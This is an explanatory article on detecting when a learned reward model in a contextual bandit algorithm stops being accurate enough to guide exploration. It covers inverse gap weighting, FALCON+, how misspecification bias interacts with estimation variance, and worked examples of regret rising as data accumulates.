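# Detecting when a learned reward model is no longer accurate enough to guide data collection

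## How does a learned reward model decide which data is collected next?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated one-step decisions. In each round, a learner sees some information, picks one of several actions, and observes how well that action worked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, so researchers call the actions arms. Companies use contextual bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and recommendations, and medical researchers use them to decide which message a health app should send.

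Many of these algorithms fit a reward model, a function that predicts the average reward of each arm from past data. The algorithm uses the model to find the arm that looks best and to decide how often to try the others. The model therefore influences the data used to fit its next version. This works well as long as the model is about as accurate as the algorithm assumes. When it is less accurate, the algorithm cuts back on arms for which it still has too little data, and the data that could correct the model becomes scarce. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been looking for tests that detect this problem while the algorithm is running.

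### The decision loop

The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates the setting with a doctor treating patients. The doctor reads a patient's medical history and symptoms (the context x), chooses one of K treatments (the arm a), and observes the outcome (the reward r) before the next patient arrives. If the reward is 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, a treatment's average reward for a given kind of patient is its recovery rate among those patients.

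The doctor observes one outcome per patient and never learns how that patient would have fared on the other K − 1 treatments. What the doctor can learn therefore depends on which treatments the doctor has tried, unlike in an ordinary prediction problem, where every example comes with its right answer.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial in which a contextual bandit chooses app notifications meant to reduce salt intake among people with high blood pressure. According to the paper, contextual bandits are the most common online learning algorithms in digital intervention trials.

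The standard version of the problem assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution, so the mix of patients stays the same over time, and that today's treatment doesn't affect which patients arrive tomorrow. Dropping the second assumption leads to full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situations the learner will face.

### Reward models, policies and regret

The learner does not know $f^*(x,a)$, the true average reward of arm $a$ in context $x$. A doctor with only a few kinds of patient could estimate it by keeping a separate tally for each kind. But a doctor may never see exactly the same medical history twice, and separate tallies require more data as the number of distinct contexts grows. The learner therefore has to generalize from similar patients.

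The analyst first fixes a model class, such as all functions that are linear in the patient's age and blood pressure. A regression procedure then picks the function in the class that best fits the data so far, which becomes the reward model $\hat f(x,a)$. The class is realizable if it contains $f^*$ and misspecified if it does not. For example, if the recovery rate for some treatment rises with age until fifty and falls afterwards, a class of straight lines in age is misspecified, and even the best line will be wrong for some patients after a million cases.

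A policy is a rule that assigns an arm, or a set of probabilities over the arms, to every context. Every reward model induces a policy of its own: always take the arm with the highest prediction. The best policy of all, $\pi^*$, takes the arm with the highest true average reward. Regret is the reward that the learner gives up by comparison with this best policy, and over T rounds it comes to

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f^*(x_t,\pi^*(x_t))-f^*(x_t,a_t)\big].$$

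If the best treatment for a patient has a recovery rate of 0.7 and the doctor gives one with a rate of 0.6, that round adds 0.1 to the total regret. An algorithm cannot compute its own regret while it runs, because the formula contains $f^*$, which is unknown. This is a large part of why the detection problem is hard.

### From predictions to probabilities

Using a reward model in the obvious way, by always choosing the arm it predicts is best, can fail badly. For example, if the best treatment happens to do poorly on its first few patients and its predicted reward falls below another treatment's, the doctor stops using it and collects no more data that could correct the mistake.

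A simple fix, called ε-greedy, is to follow the model in most rounds and pick an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction ε of them. This wastes effort because the random rounds are as likely to test an arm that looks hopeless as one that looks nearly as good as the leader. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a regret bound for ε-greedy that grows like $T^{2/3}$ in the number of rounds $T$, while the best possible rate is $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, ignoring other factors, these are 10,000 and 1,000.

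Inverse gap weighting reaches the better rate by spreading the trials according to the predictions. Abe and Long introduced the rule in 1999; the descriptive name appears in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Let $\hat a$ be the arm with the highest prediction in context x. The predicted gap of any other arm is the difference between the top prediction and its own. Each arm other than $\hat a$ gets the probability

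$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat f(x,\hat a)-\hat f(x,a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets whatever probability remains. The resulting randomized rule is the exploration policy. The number γ is the exploitation parameter: the larger it is, the more strongly the policy favours the predicted best arm.

Suppose a model predicts recovery rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for three treatments for a patient, so the second and third fall short of the first by 0.1 and 0.3. At γ = 20, the second treatment is chosen with probability 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20 and the third with probability 1/(3 + 6) ≈ 0.11, which leaves about 0.69 for the first. At γ = 200, these probabilities become 1/23 ≈ 0.04 and 1/63 ≈ 0.02, which leaves about 0.94 for the first.

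| | γ = 0 | γ = 20 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the arm predicted at 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the arm predicted at 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the arm predicted at 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Reward lost per round if the predictions are right | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

Out of a thousand patients like this one, about 111 would receive the third treatment at γ = 20 and about 16 at γ = 200. If the predictions are right, the larger γ is better, because the doctor loses about 9 recoveries instead of 53. But if the third treatment is actually the best of the three, the doctor collects only about a seventh as much evidence of that with the larger γ.

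### Why γ depends on the model's error

How large γ should be depends on how far one can trust the predictions, and there is an inequality that makes this exact. For a version of the rule that differs only in its constants, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that in any context

$$\text{regret per round}\;\le\;\frac{K}{\gamma}+\gamma\cdot\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(\hat f(x,a)-f^*(x,a))^2\big].$$

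The expectation on the right is the model's squared error averaged over arms, weighted by how often the exploration policy picks each one. The inequality holds for every $\hat f$ and $f^*$, without any assumption about the model class.

The term K/γ accounts for the expected loss from exploring. If the predictions are exactly right, the policy takes an arm with gap g with probability 1/(K + γg) and loses g each time. The expected loss from that arm is therefore g/(K + γg), which is less than 1/γ however large g is. There are K − 1 such arms, so their total expected loss is less than K/γ.

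The other term covers the price of being wrong. The worrying case is a treatment that is truly the best but that the model underrates, because the policy then picks it rarely and its error hardly shows in the average. Suppose that the model is right about $\hat a$ and underrates the truly best arm by an amount e. The predicted gap of that arm must be smaller than e, or it would not be the best. The policy therefore still picks it with a probability of at least 1/(K + γe), and the mistake adds at least e²/(K + γe) to the average squared error. Multiply this by γ, add K/γ, and the sum always exceeds e, which in turn is at least as large as the reward lost by taking $\hat a$ instead. So the rule never lets the probability of an arm fall so fast that a costly mistake could vanish from the average. (The full proof also handles errors in the prediction for $\hat a$.)

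Raising γ shrinks one term and inflates the other. The two are equal when

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{K}{\text{squared error}}},$$

and this choice makes the bound as small as it can be, at twice the square root of K times the squared error. With three arms, γ = 20 is the right setting for a squared error of 0.0075, which means predictions that are typically off by about 0.09. A gap of 0.1 between two treatments is hardly larger than that, so it makes sense to keep trying the runner-up. The setting γ = 200 belongs to a squared error a hundred times smaller, with predictions off by about 0.009, and at that precision a gap of 0.1 is strong evidence.

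The algorithm cannot compute the squared error, because that requires $f^*$, so it uses an assumed value in the formula. Suppose the assumed value is 0.000075, which gives γ = 200, but the true error is 0.0075. The bound becomes 0.015 + 1.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss per round can never exceed 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. If the assumed value is instead 0.0075 and the true error is 0.000075, then γ = 20 and the bound is about 0.15, when 0.03 was attainable. The algorithm explores more than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Underestimating the error is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes γ too large and the algorithm explores too little.

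### FALCON+, the standard procedure

The most influential way of turning this into a complete algorithm is FALCON+, which Simchi-Levi and Xu introduced in *Bypassing the Monster* (2020). It divides time into epochs, blocks of rounds that usually double in length, and keeps the reward model and γ fixed within each block. At the start of an epoch the algorithm

1. fits a new reward model by ordinary regression, using only the data from the epoch just finished,
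2. looks up the error that the regression method should have at that sample size, and computes γ from it,
3. applies inverse gap weighting with this model and this γ to every context until the epoch ends.

The algorithm fits the model to records from only one epoch because the exploration policy stayed the same throughout that epoch. The records are therefore independent draws from a single distribution, as standard error guarantees for regression require. Doubling the epoch length keeps the computation light. If the first epoch lasts two rounds, twenty epochs cover a million rounds. The paper's main result is that the algorithm attains the statistically optimal regret with a number of model fits that grows only with the logarithm of T.

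The rule for γ in epoch m is

$$\gamma_m=c\,\sqrt{K/\xi_m},$$

where c is a constant and ξ_m is a known bound on the squared error that comes from having limited data. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, point out what this means for the choice of class. A small class, such as linear functions, needs little data, so ξ falls fast and γ climbs fast. A rich class has to explore for longer. When ξ is roughly proportional to one over the sample size, each doubling of the epoch multiplies γ by about 1.4, and going from γ = 20 to γ = 200 takes about seven epochs.

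This schedule raises γ as the sample size grows, regardless of how well the model performs, so the analyst could write it down before the first patient arrives. Under realizability this is harmless, because limited data is the only source of error and ξ bounds all of it.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends FALCON to problems with very many actions and keeps its basic design. The method runs in epochs, fits each model to the previous epoch's data, and exploits more when its parameter γ is larger. Its main analysis also assumes realizability.

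### What "accurate enough" means

A reward model is accurate enough to guide data collection if its error stays within the bound used to set γ. If its predictions are off by 0.09 and γ was set for an error of 0.09, the model is accurate enough, though the algorithm explores a good deal. A more accurate model, with predictions off by 0.03, is not accurate enough if γ was set for an error of 0.009.

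The standard also limits only the average squared error over the contexts that occur and the arms that the exploration policy picks, so a model may be far off for some rare kind of patient and still pass. A model can also pass in one epoch and fail in a later one without getting any worse, because γ keeps rising and a higher γ requires a smaller error.

In *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits*, Krishnamurthy, Propp and Athey (2024) state the aim as exploiting as much as possible while still gathering data that can be used to estimate useful reward models. If the model class is misspecified, the formula for γ serves that aim only for a while, because ξ does not include the model's bias, the part of its error that remains however much data is collected.

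## What are the two parts of the model's error, and when does one overtake the other?

Most reward models in use have some bias. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives two reasons for this: analysts rarely know the process that generates the rewards, and they often choose a simple model on purpose because it is more stable when data is scarce. For example, a doctor may model recovery rates as linear in age while knowing that they aren't.

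To allow for this, theorists add a constant to the error bound. Suppose that an exploration policy p collects n independent records and a regression procedure fits $\hat f$ to them. Then, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\hat f(x,a)-f^*(x,a))^2\big]\;\le\;B+\xi(n,\zeta).$$

The left-hand side is the model's squared error, averaged over the contexts that occur and the arms that p picks. The small failure probability ζ, say 0.05, allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. B is the bias and ξ is the estimation variance. In *Proportional Response*, Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) assume that the regression procedure satisfies the inequality, where B is a fixed but unknown number and ξ is a function that the algorithm can compute.

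### The bias, B

The exact definition is

$$B=\max_{p}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(f(x,a)-f^*(x,a))^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the model class. It is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix an exploration policy, find the model in the class with the smallest squared error under that policy, and write down the error that remains. B is the largest remainder that any exploration policy can produce.

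A small example shows why the maximum is there. Suppose that patients are equally split among ages 30, 50 and 70. A new drug cures 40%, 70% and 40% of these groups, respectively, while an old drug cures 50% of each. The model class uses one straight line in age to predict each drug's cure rate. A flat line fits the old drug perfectly, so all the bias comes from the new one.

| Who receives the new drug | Best line's prediction at 30, 50 and 70 | Squared error that remains |
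|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Half of each age group | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Only patients aged 30 and 50 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0 |

In the last row the line passes exactly through the two groups that take the drug and then carries on upwards, to a predicted recovery rate of 1.0 for 70-year-olds whose true rate is 0.4. Nobody aged 70 takes the drug, so the mistake does not count. (Inverse gap weighting never lets a probability fall all the way to zero, but this changes little: if 2% of the 70-year-olds received the drug, the remaining error would still be only about 0.002.)

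The class would look realizable under that policy alone. But the doctor will now see a prediction of 1.0 for 70-year-olds and start giving them the drug, and no straight line fits all three groups. Ordinary regression has one data distribution and so one remainder, whereas a bandit algorithm changes its distribution at every epoch based on what it has seen. A guarantee that covers every epoch therefore needs an upper bound on the remainder that holds for every exploration policy. Here that bound is 0.02, which is reached by the policy that gives everyone the new drug.

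Published definitions of B take the maximum over slightly different sets of policies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2021 paper includes only policies that respond to a context through the predictions of some model in the class, such as greedy choice, ε-greedy and inverse gap weighting. Their 2024 paper on model selection includes all exploration policies, which can make B larger but not smaller. In the doctor's example, both definitions give 0.02.

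The bound covers the model's error only under the policy that collected its data, but the algorithm uses the model to build a new policy. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how much this change can increase the error when the class is misspecified. Suppose one model in the class is off by 0.1 everywhere, for a squared error of 0.01, and another is exact in 95% of cases and off by 0.44 in the remaining 5%, for an average squared error of 0.0097. With unlimited data, least squares picks the second model because its average is lower. If a later policy visits only the cases in that 5%, the squared error rises to 0.19, whereas the first model's would have stayed at 0.01. In general, the error can grow by a factor of as much as the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the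 old one visit the same case.

Proofs about bandit algorithms therefore must also show that the old policy tried the relevant arms often enough. Inverse gap weighting helps because it makes an arm rare only if the old model predicted a large gap for it.

### The estimation variance, ξ

In the 2024 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give ξ a form that covers many regression procedures. For a single model class it is

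$$\xi(n,\zeta)=C\left(\frac{d\,\ln(n/\zeta)}{n}\right)^{\rho},$$

where C is a known constant, d measures the complexity of the class, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the error falls. For linear functions and many other common classes ρ = 1, so doubling the data halves ξ, apart from the logarithm. With ρ = 1/2, halving ξ takes four times as much data.

For a finite class, ξ is proportional to ln(number of models/ζ)/n. With a thousand models and ζ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(20,000) ≈ 9.9, so ξ is about 10/n if the constant of proportionality is 1. Cutting the failure probability ζ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the logarithm only to 13.8, which increases ξ by about 40%. Using a more complex class increases ξ far more, because ξ grows in direct proportion to d when ρ = 1.

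No reward appears anywhere in these formulas, which is why the analyst can fix the schedule for γ in advance.

### How this differs from textbook bias and variance

The names "bias" and "variance" come from a related but different decomposition, which considers models fitted to many separate samples of n records. Textbook bias is the squared distance between the truth and the average of these models, and textbook variance is how widely the models scatter around that average. B instead measures the distance from the truth to the best model in the class, which many authors call approximation error. ξ bounds the fitted model's excess risk, meaning how much worse it is than that best model. This bound holds with high probability for a single sample, whereas textbook variance is an average over samples.

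Variance and bias have long been confused with estimation error and approximation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents the first pair as the statisticians' names for the second, while *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the pairs are similar but not the same. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, work out the exact relation, in which textbook bias is the approximation error plus another term that can be negative.

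Brown and Ali's simplest illustration uses regression stumps, models that predict one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has three levels, so it is not a stump, and it may fit better than any stump can. In an experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, they found that the textbook bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although even the best tree in the class still had some error. The best tree's error matters for a bandit algorithm because the algorithm acts on one fitted tree, which cannot beat the best one in the class. B can therefore be positive while the textbook bias is zero. The two decompositions agree for ordinary least squares with a linear model, which is probably why the distinction rarely causes trouble.

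*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that for a linear class, the fitted model's error is exactly the error of the best model plus the squared distance between the fitted model and the best one. For other classes, a cross term can appear, and the sum is then no longer exact. The 2024 paper on model selection uses a slightly looser bound, in which B is multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The calculations below set that constant to 1.

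Reward noise is separate from both parts of the error. If a patient recovers with probability 0.7, even a perfect prediction of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 against the actual outcome, which is 0 or 1. Neither B nor ξ includes this noise, because the bound compares predictions with the true average reward $f^*$ rather than with individual outcomes.

### The crossover

At first ξ is large, and as data accumulates it shrinks towards zero while B stays where it is. As long as ξ is at least as large as B,

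$$B+\xi\;\le\;2\xi,$$

and the algorithm can compute the right-hand side without knowing B. So it can behave as if the class were realizable, provided that it doubles its estimate of the error. Since γ depends on the square root of the error, doubling the estimate lowers γ by a factor of only about 1.4, which is a small price for covering a bias of unknown size.

The inequality fails once ξ falls below B. For example, if ξ = 10/n and B = 0.01, ξ equals B at n = 1,000 and is smaller for larger n.

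| Records, n | ξ | Error bound, B + ξ | Error the algorithm assumes, 2ξ | Bound divided by assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 50.5 |

The change at the crossover is gradual. At 2,000 records the bound is 50% higher than the assumed error, and the mismatch then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. More data lowers the bound from 0.02 at 1,000 records to 0.011 at 10,000, but never below 0.01. With three arms, using this bound as the error in γ = √(K/error) would never give a γ above √(3/0.01) ≈ 17, however long the algorithm ran.

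These figures are all upper bounds, so the model's actual error may be smaller. The doctor's line for patients aged 30 and 50 had no error under the policy that produced it, even though B was 0.02. After the crossover, the algorithm has lost its guarantee but may still be accurate, depending on the case.

With the general form of ξ, and treating the logarithm as roughly constant, the crossover comes at

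$$n\approx d\,\ln(n/\zeta)\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

A class with a tenth of the bias reaches its crossover ten times later when ρ = 1 and a hundred times later when ρ = 1/2. The same bias is therefore less urgent for a regression procedure that learns slowly, because estimation variance dominates the procedure's error for longer.

### The safe epoch

FALCON+ and its relatives update their models only at the end of an epoch, so in practice the crossover falls in one epoch or another. The safe epoch is the last one for which

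$$\xi(n_m,\zeta_m)\ge B,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of records from epoch m that go into the fit and $\zeta_m$ is the failure probability set aside for that epoch. The three papers by Krishnamurthy and colleagues use slightly different versions. The 2021 paper fits to the whole epoch, the 2024 paper fits to half of it and Krishnamurthy and colleagues in 2023 fit to a third, because the later algorithms keep some records aside for testing. These choices move the safe epoch by an epoch or two without changing the idea.

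In the running example, suppose the first epoch ends at round 2 and each later epoch ends at twice the final round of the one before. Epoch 10 then covers rounds 513 to 1,024. It has 512 records, so ξ is about 0.0195, above B = 0.01. Epoch 11 has 1,024 records, so ξ is about 0.0098, just below B. The safe epoch is therefore epoch 10. The guarantee still covers the algorithm throughout epoch 11, because the model it uses there comes from epoch 10's data. The algorithm first uses a model without a guarantee in epoch 12, which starts at round 2,049.

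If B were 0.0001 instead, the last safe epoch would be epoch 17, and if the class were realizable, every epoch would be safe. The schedule for ξ and γ would be identical in all three cases. The algorithm has the exact value of one side of the inequality but no direct information about the other, because B depends on the true average rewards. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, discuss two closely related measures of misspecification and remark that neither appears to be estimable without knowing those rewards. An algorithm can only hope to detect a consequence of passing the last safe epoch.

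### Other ways to measure misspecification

Many papers use a stricter measure than B, called uniform error. A class has uniform error ε if its best model is never off by more than ε, for any arm in any context:

$$\varepsilon=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\sup_{x,a}\;|f(x,a)-f^*(x,a)|.$$

The worst-case error ε should be compared with √B, the average error, because B is in squared units. √B is never larger than ε, since a model that is off by at most ε everywhere has a squared error of at most ε² under every exploration policy. It can be much smaller. Suppose that every model in the class is off by at least 0.5 for one patient in 10,000, and that one model is off by exactly 0.5 for that patient and right for everyone else. Then ε is 0.5, while √B is at most 0.005.

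Foster and colleagues use a measure between these two, which averages the squared error over contexts but takes the worst arm in each. They argue that such an average gives tighter guarantees. Amortila and colleagues argue for uniform error because a model that is close to the truth everywhere stays accurate whatever data comes next, while a model that is accurate on average over one particular distribution may not. B is a compromise suited to bandits. It averages over contexts, whose distribution does not change, and takes the worst case over exploration policies, which do change.

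Uniform error remains common in 2026. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses it for linear rewards, and Qin and Zhang use it in their extension to misspecified classes. Their B is a squared uniform level, so it can be larger than the B defined here. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies algorithms that are penalized for straying from a reference policy. Its bandit result assumes that the analyst knows the uniform error and builds it into the bonus that encourages exploration. An analyst who knew the uniform error would have nothing left to detect, but it is seldom known.

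Policy-class bias, β, measures error in decisions instead of predictions. It is the difference in average reward between the best possible policy and the best policy that some model in the class induces. In the doctor's example, the best possible policy gives the new drug to 50-year-olds and the old drug to everyone else, and cures 56.7% of patients. Straight lines cannot induce this policy, because the new drug's line minus the old drug's is itself a line, which cannot be positive at 50 and negative at both 30 and 70. The best policy that lines can induce also gives the new drug to one neighbouring group and cures 53.3%, so β is about 0.033.

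If the old drug instead cures only 30% of patients, the new drug is better at every age. A flat line is then enough to identify the better drug, so β falls to zero even though the predictions are exactly as wrong as before.

| | Old drug cures 50% | Old drug cures 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error, ε | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average error, √B | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Policy-class bias, β | 0.033 | 0 |

A small B always means a small β, so the best available policy can lose a lot of reward only if the model class has a substantial bias. To see why, take the model that fits best when the algorithm picks arms uniformly at random. Its squared errors, summed over all K arms, average at most KB. The policy it induces can lose reward only through the model's errors on two arms, the one the policy chooses and the one that is truly best, and a short calculation then gives β ≤ √(2KB). A biased model may still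 lead to perfect choices, but the safe epoch depends on B alone, so it ends just as soon for a harmless bias as for a harmful one of the same size.

### What a richer class changes

The analyst could reduce the bias by choosing a richer class from the start. If a class contains every model in a simpler one, its best model is at least as good under every exploration policy, so B, with the maximum taken over all policies, cannot increase. The richer class also has a larger d, and therefore a larger ξ at every sample size. A smaller B and a larger ξ both make the crossover happen later.

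Suppose the doctor can choose between straight lines, curves with one bend, and a very flexible class, with the following illustrative values.

| | Straight lines | Curves | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation variance, ξ | 10/n | 20/n | 100/n |
| Bias, B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Crossover | 1,000 records | 20,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
| B + ξ at 500 records | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.200 |
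| B + ξ at 10,000 records | 0.0110 | 0.0030 | 0.0101 |
| B + ξ at 1,000,000 records | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

Straight lines have the lowest bound at 500 records, curves at 10,000 and the flexible class at a million. A doctor who starts with the flexible class is safe for a very long time but must explore heavily throughout the early epochs, when lines or curves would already give useful predictions. In the 2024 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that looking for one class that is best at every time horizon may be the wrong goal, and that the algorithm should use the simplest class whose estimation variance still exceeds its bias.

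However, a class can reach the end of its safe period before it is time to switch to a richer one. Curves overtake straight lines at about 1,100 records, almost exactly when the lines reach their crossover. But curves reach their own crossover at 20,000 records, and the flexible class's bound falls below theirs only after about 89,000. Between those two points, curves are still the best choice for prediction, even though 2ξ is no longer a reliable measure of their error.

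## Why can more data make the choices worse?

Once estimation variance falls below the bias, the algorithm loses its guarantee, but its choices may still be good. Whether they get worse depends on how the model and the data affect each other. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand.

### A good policy that leads to a bad model

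The context x is a single number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Arm 1 gives an average reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while arm 2 always gives 0.5. The best policy chooses arm 1 when x is above 0.5 and arm 2 when it is below, and averages a reward of 0.75 per round. The model class represents each arm's average reward as a straight line in x. A flat line fits arm 2 exactly, but no straight line can match arm 1's jump from 0 to 1.

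Suppose the algorithm starts by picking arms at random, so that the records for each arm cover the whole range of x. Least squares then gives arm 1 the line 1.5x − 0.25. This line fits arm 1 poorly, predicting −0.25 at one end of the range and 1.25 at the other, with a mean squared error of 0.0625. B has the same value here, because always picking arm 1 is the least favourable policy for the class. But the line crosses 0.5 exactly at x = 0.5, so the policy it induces is optimal. The policy-class bias β is zero, and the model's errors don't reduce the policy's reward.

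Suppose the algorithm follows this optimal policy and refits the model using only the new data. It takes arm 1 only when x is above 0.5, where the reward is always 1, so the best line through that arm's data is flat at 1. The line for arm 2 stays at 0.5. Both lines fit the new data perfectly, but the model now predicts that arm 1 is better in every context, so the new policy always picks it. That policy's average reward is 0.5 a round, for a regret of 0.25, which is no better than choosing an arm at random.

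A little exploration may not prevent this. Suppose the algorithm takes arm 1 in every context above 0.5 and in some fraction of the contexts below 0.5. With unlimited data, the refitted model would behave as follows.

| Fraction of contexts below 0.5 that get arm 1 | Squared error on the collected data | Where the new policy picks arm 1 | Regret per round of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | x above 0.47 | 0.016 |
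| 10% | 0.023 | x above 0.29 | 0.103 |
| 2% | 0.008 | everywhere | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | everywhere | 0.25 |

Further down the table, the fit improves but the decisions get worse, because records that would contradict the line become rarer. The line for arm 1 doesn't drop below 0.5 anywhere until the fraction exceeds about 4%. More data of the same kind would not help, since these figures already exclude sampling error.

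### Why confidence intervals do not prevent it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated this example with LinUCB, a widely used algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's predicted reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The rewards had little noise (a variance of 0.01), and the algorithm updated its model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the lines were close to those for evenly spread data and regret was small. The algorithm then went on choosing arm 1 almost only above 0.5, and the line for arm 1 drifted away from 1.5x − 0.25. Regret per round, averaged over 100 runs, rose again. (The paper's own remedy is to constrain the regression so that the model cannot drift far.)

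The bonus is meant to make the algorithm try arms whose rewards are uncertain. Its size depends on the width of a confidence interval around the prediction, and the formula for that width assumes that the true relationship is a straight line.

Suppose arm 1 has 100 records, all with x spread evenly above 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 0.25 the true value is 0, but the model predicts a reward of 1, with the usual 95% interval running from about 0.93 to 1.07. With 10,000 records, the interval narrows to about 0.993 to 1.007. The interval allows somewhat for extrapolation, since it is 3.6 times as wide at x = 0.25 as in the middle of the data. But it covers only uncertainty about the height and slope of the line, which shrinks toward zero as records accumulate. The formula does not account for the possibility that the reward drops to 0 outside the observed range.

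Even a tiny bias can have this effect. In an appendix, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a family of problems in which arm 1's reward is 1 for a band of at most 5% of contexts, at the top of the range, and 0.1 everywhere else. Arm 2's reward starts at 1 and falls linearly as the context x rises, and arm 2 is the better choice everywhere outside the band.

Under the optimal policy, all the records for arm 1 come from the band. The refitted model therefore predicts 1 for arm 1 everywhere and always picks it, with a regret of at least 0.4275 a round. A flat line at 0.1 is wrong only inside the band, so narrowing the band can make B arbitrarily small. If the band contains one context in a thousand, B is below 0.001, but the regret is still at least 0.4275 a round.

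LinUCB's confidence intervals would narrow around this wrong model, and so would the Bayesian posterior from which Thompson sampling draws a random model to pick arms. This argument assumes that all the data come from the optimal policy, so it shows how much damage a refit can do but not how often a running algorithm would end up with such data.

### FALCON+ on the same example

In their other 2021 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran FALCON+ on the step-function example 50 times, with much noisier rewards (a variance of 1). FALCON+ swung back and forth, whereas LinUCB had drifted gradually. This is probably partly because FALCON+ fits each model only to data from the previous epoch, so after a single lopsided epoch, the next model uses none of the balanced data collected earlier.

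For about the first seven epochs, γ was small and the algorithm chose arms almost at random. The fitted lines were close to the ones for evenly spread data, but the policy did not yet rely on them much. By epoch 8, γ had grown enough for the policy to be nearly optimal, and regret was low. But the data from epoch 8 was lopsided and produced a very different model, so the algorithm made many mistakes in epoch 9. Those mistakes included trying arm 1 below 0.5, which supplied the missing records, so the model for epoch 10 was good again. By then γ was even larger. The policy again became nearly optimal and collected lopsided data, and the cycle repeated.

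Regret in individual runs alternated between very low and very high levels. The average over all 50 runs fell at first and later rose, even though the algorithm had more data in every epoch than in the one before. The fitted models did not seem to converge. (A modified algorithm, Safe-FALCON, avoided the later rise in the same simulation.)

In the example, a straight line is enough to make every decision correctly, so β = 0. A bias that looks harmless by this measure can still cause regret, because β describes the best policy in the class, and the algorithm may not stay with that policy.

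### How γ multiplies the bias

The general reason lies in the inequality behind inverse gap weighting. With B + ξ as the squared error, and up to constants, it becomes

$$\text{regret per round}\;\lesssim\;\frac{K}{\gamma}+\gamma\,(B+\xi).$$

The algorithm sets γ to roughly √(K/ξ), which turns the right-hand side into

$$2\sqrt{K\xi}\;+\;B\sqrt{\frac{K}{\xi}}.$$

Under realizability, the only term is 2√(Kξ), which shrinks as data accumulates. Without realizability, there is also a bias term with ξ in the denominator, so it grows as data accumulates. It grows because more data increases γ, which multiplies the bias, not because the bias itself increases.

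For example, a problem might have four arms and B = 0.0001, so that predictions are typically off by 0.01. This example assumes zero estimation error, which is the best case for the algorithm.

| γ | Cost of exploring, K/γ | Cost of the bias, γB | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 1.00 |

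The bound is as bad at γ = 2,000, where the algorithm explores too little, as at γ = 20, where it explores too much. If ξ is proportional to one over the sample size, raising γ from 200 to 2,000 takes a hundred times as much data and makes the bound five times as large.

With ξ included, the bound is lowest when ξ = B/2, soon after the crossover. Its value there is about 2.8√(KB), or 0.057 in this example. Some loss of this order can be unavoidable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct problems in which any policy that depends on the context only through a model in the class loses at least √((K − 1)B) a round, or about 0.017 in this example. The bound grows after its lowest point only because γ keeps being raised, so that growth can be avoided.

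The bound can rise without regret rising. In the step-function example, K = 2 and B = 0.0625, so the bound is never lower than about 1, which makes it uninformative at every γ. Yet regret was close to zero in some epochs and high in others.

### Why a good fit does not carry over to the next policy

Replacing the squared error with B + ξ also skipped a step. B + ξ bounds the error only under the previous epoch's policy, but the inequality uses the error under the current policy. In the 2% row of the earlier table, the model's squared error is 0.008 under the policy that collected the data and 0.32, forty times as much, under the new policy, which always picks arm 1.

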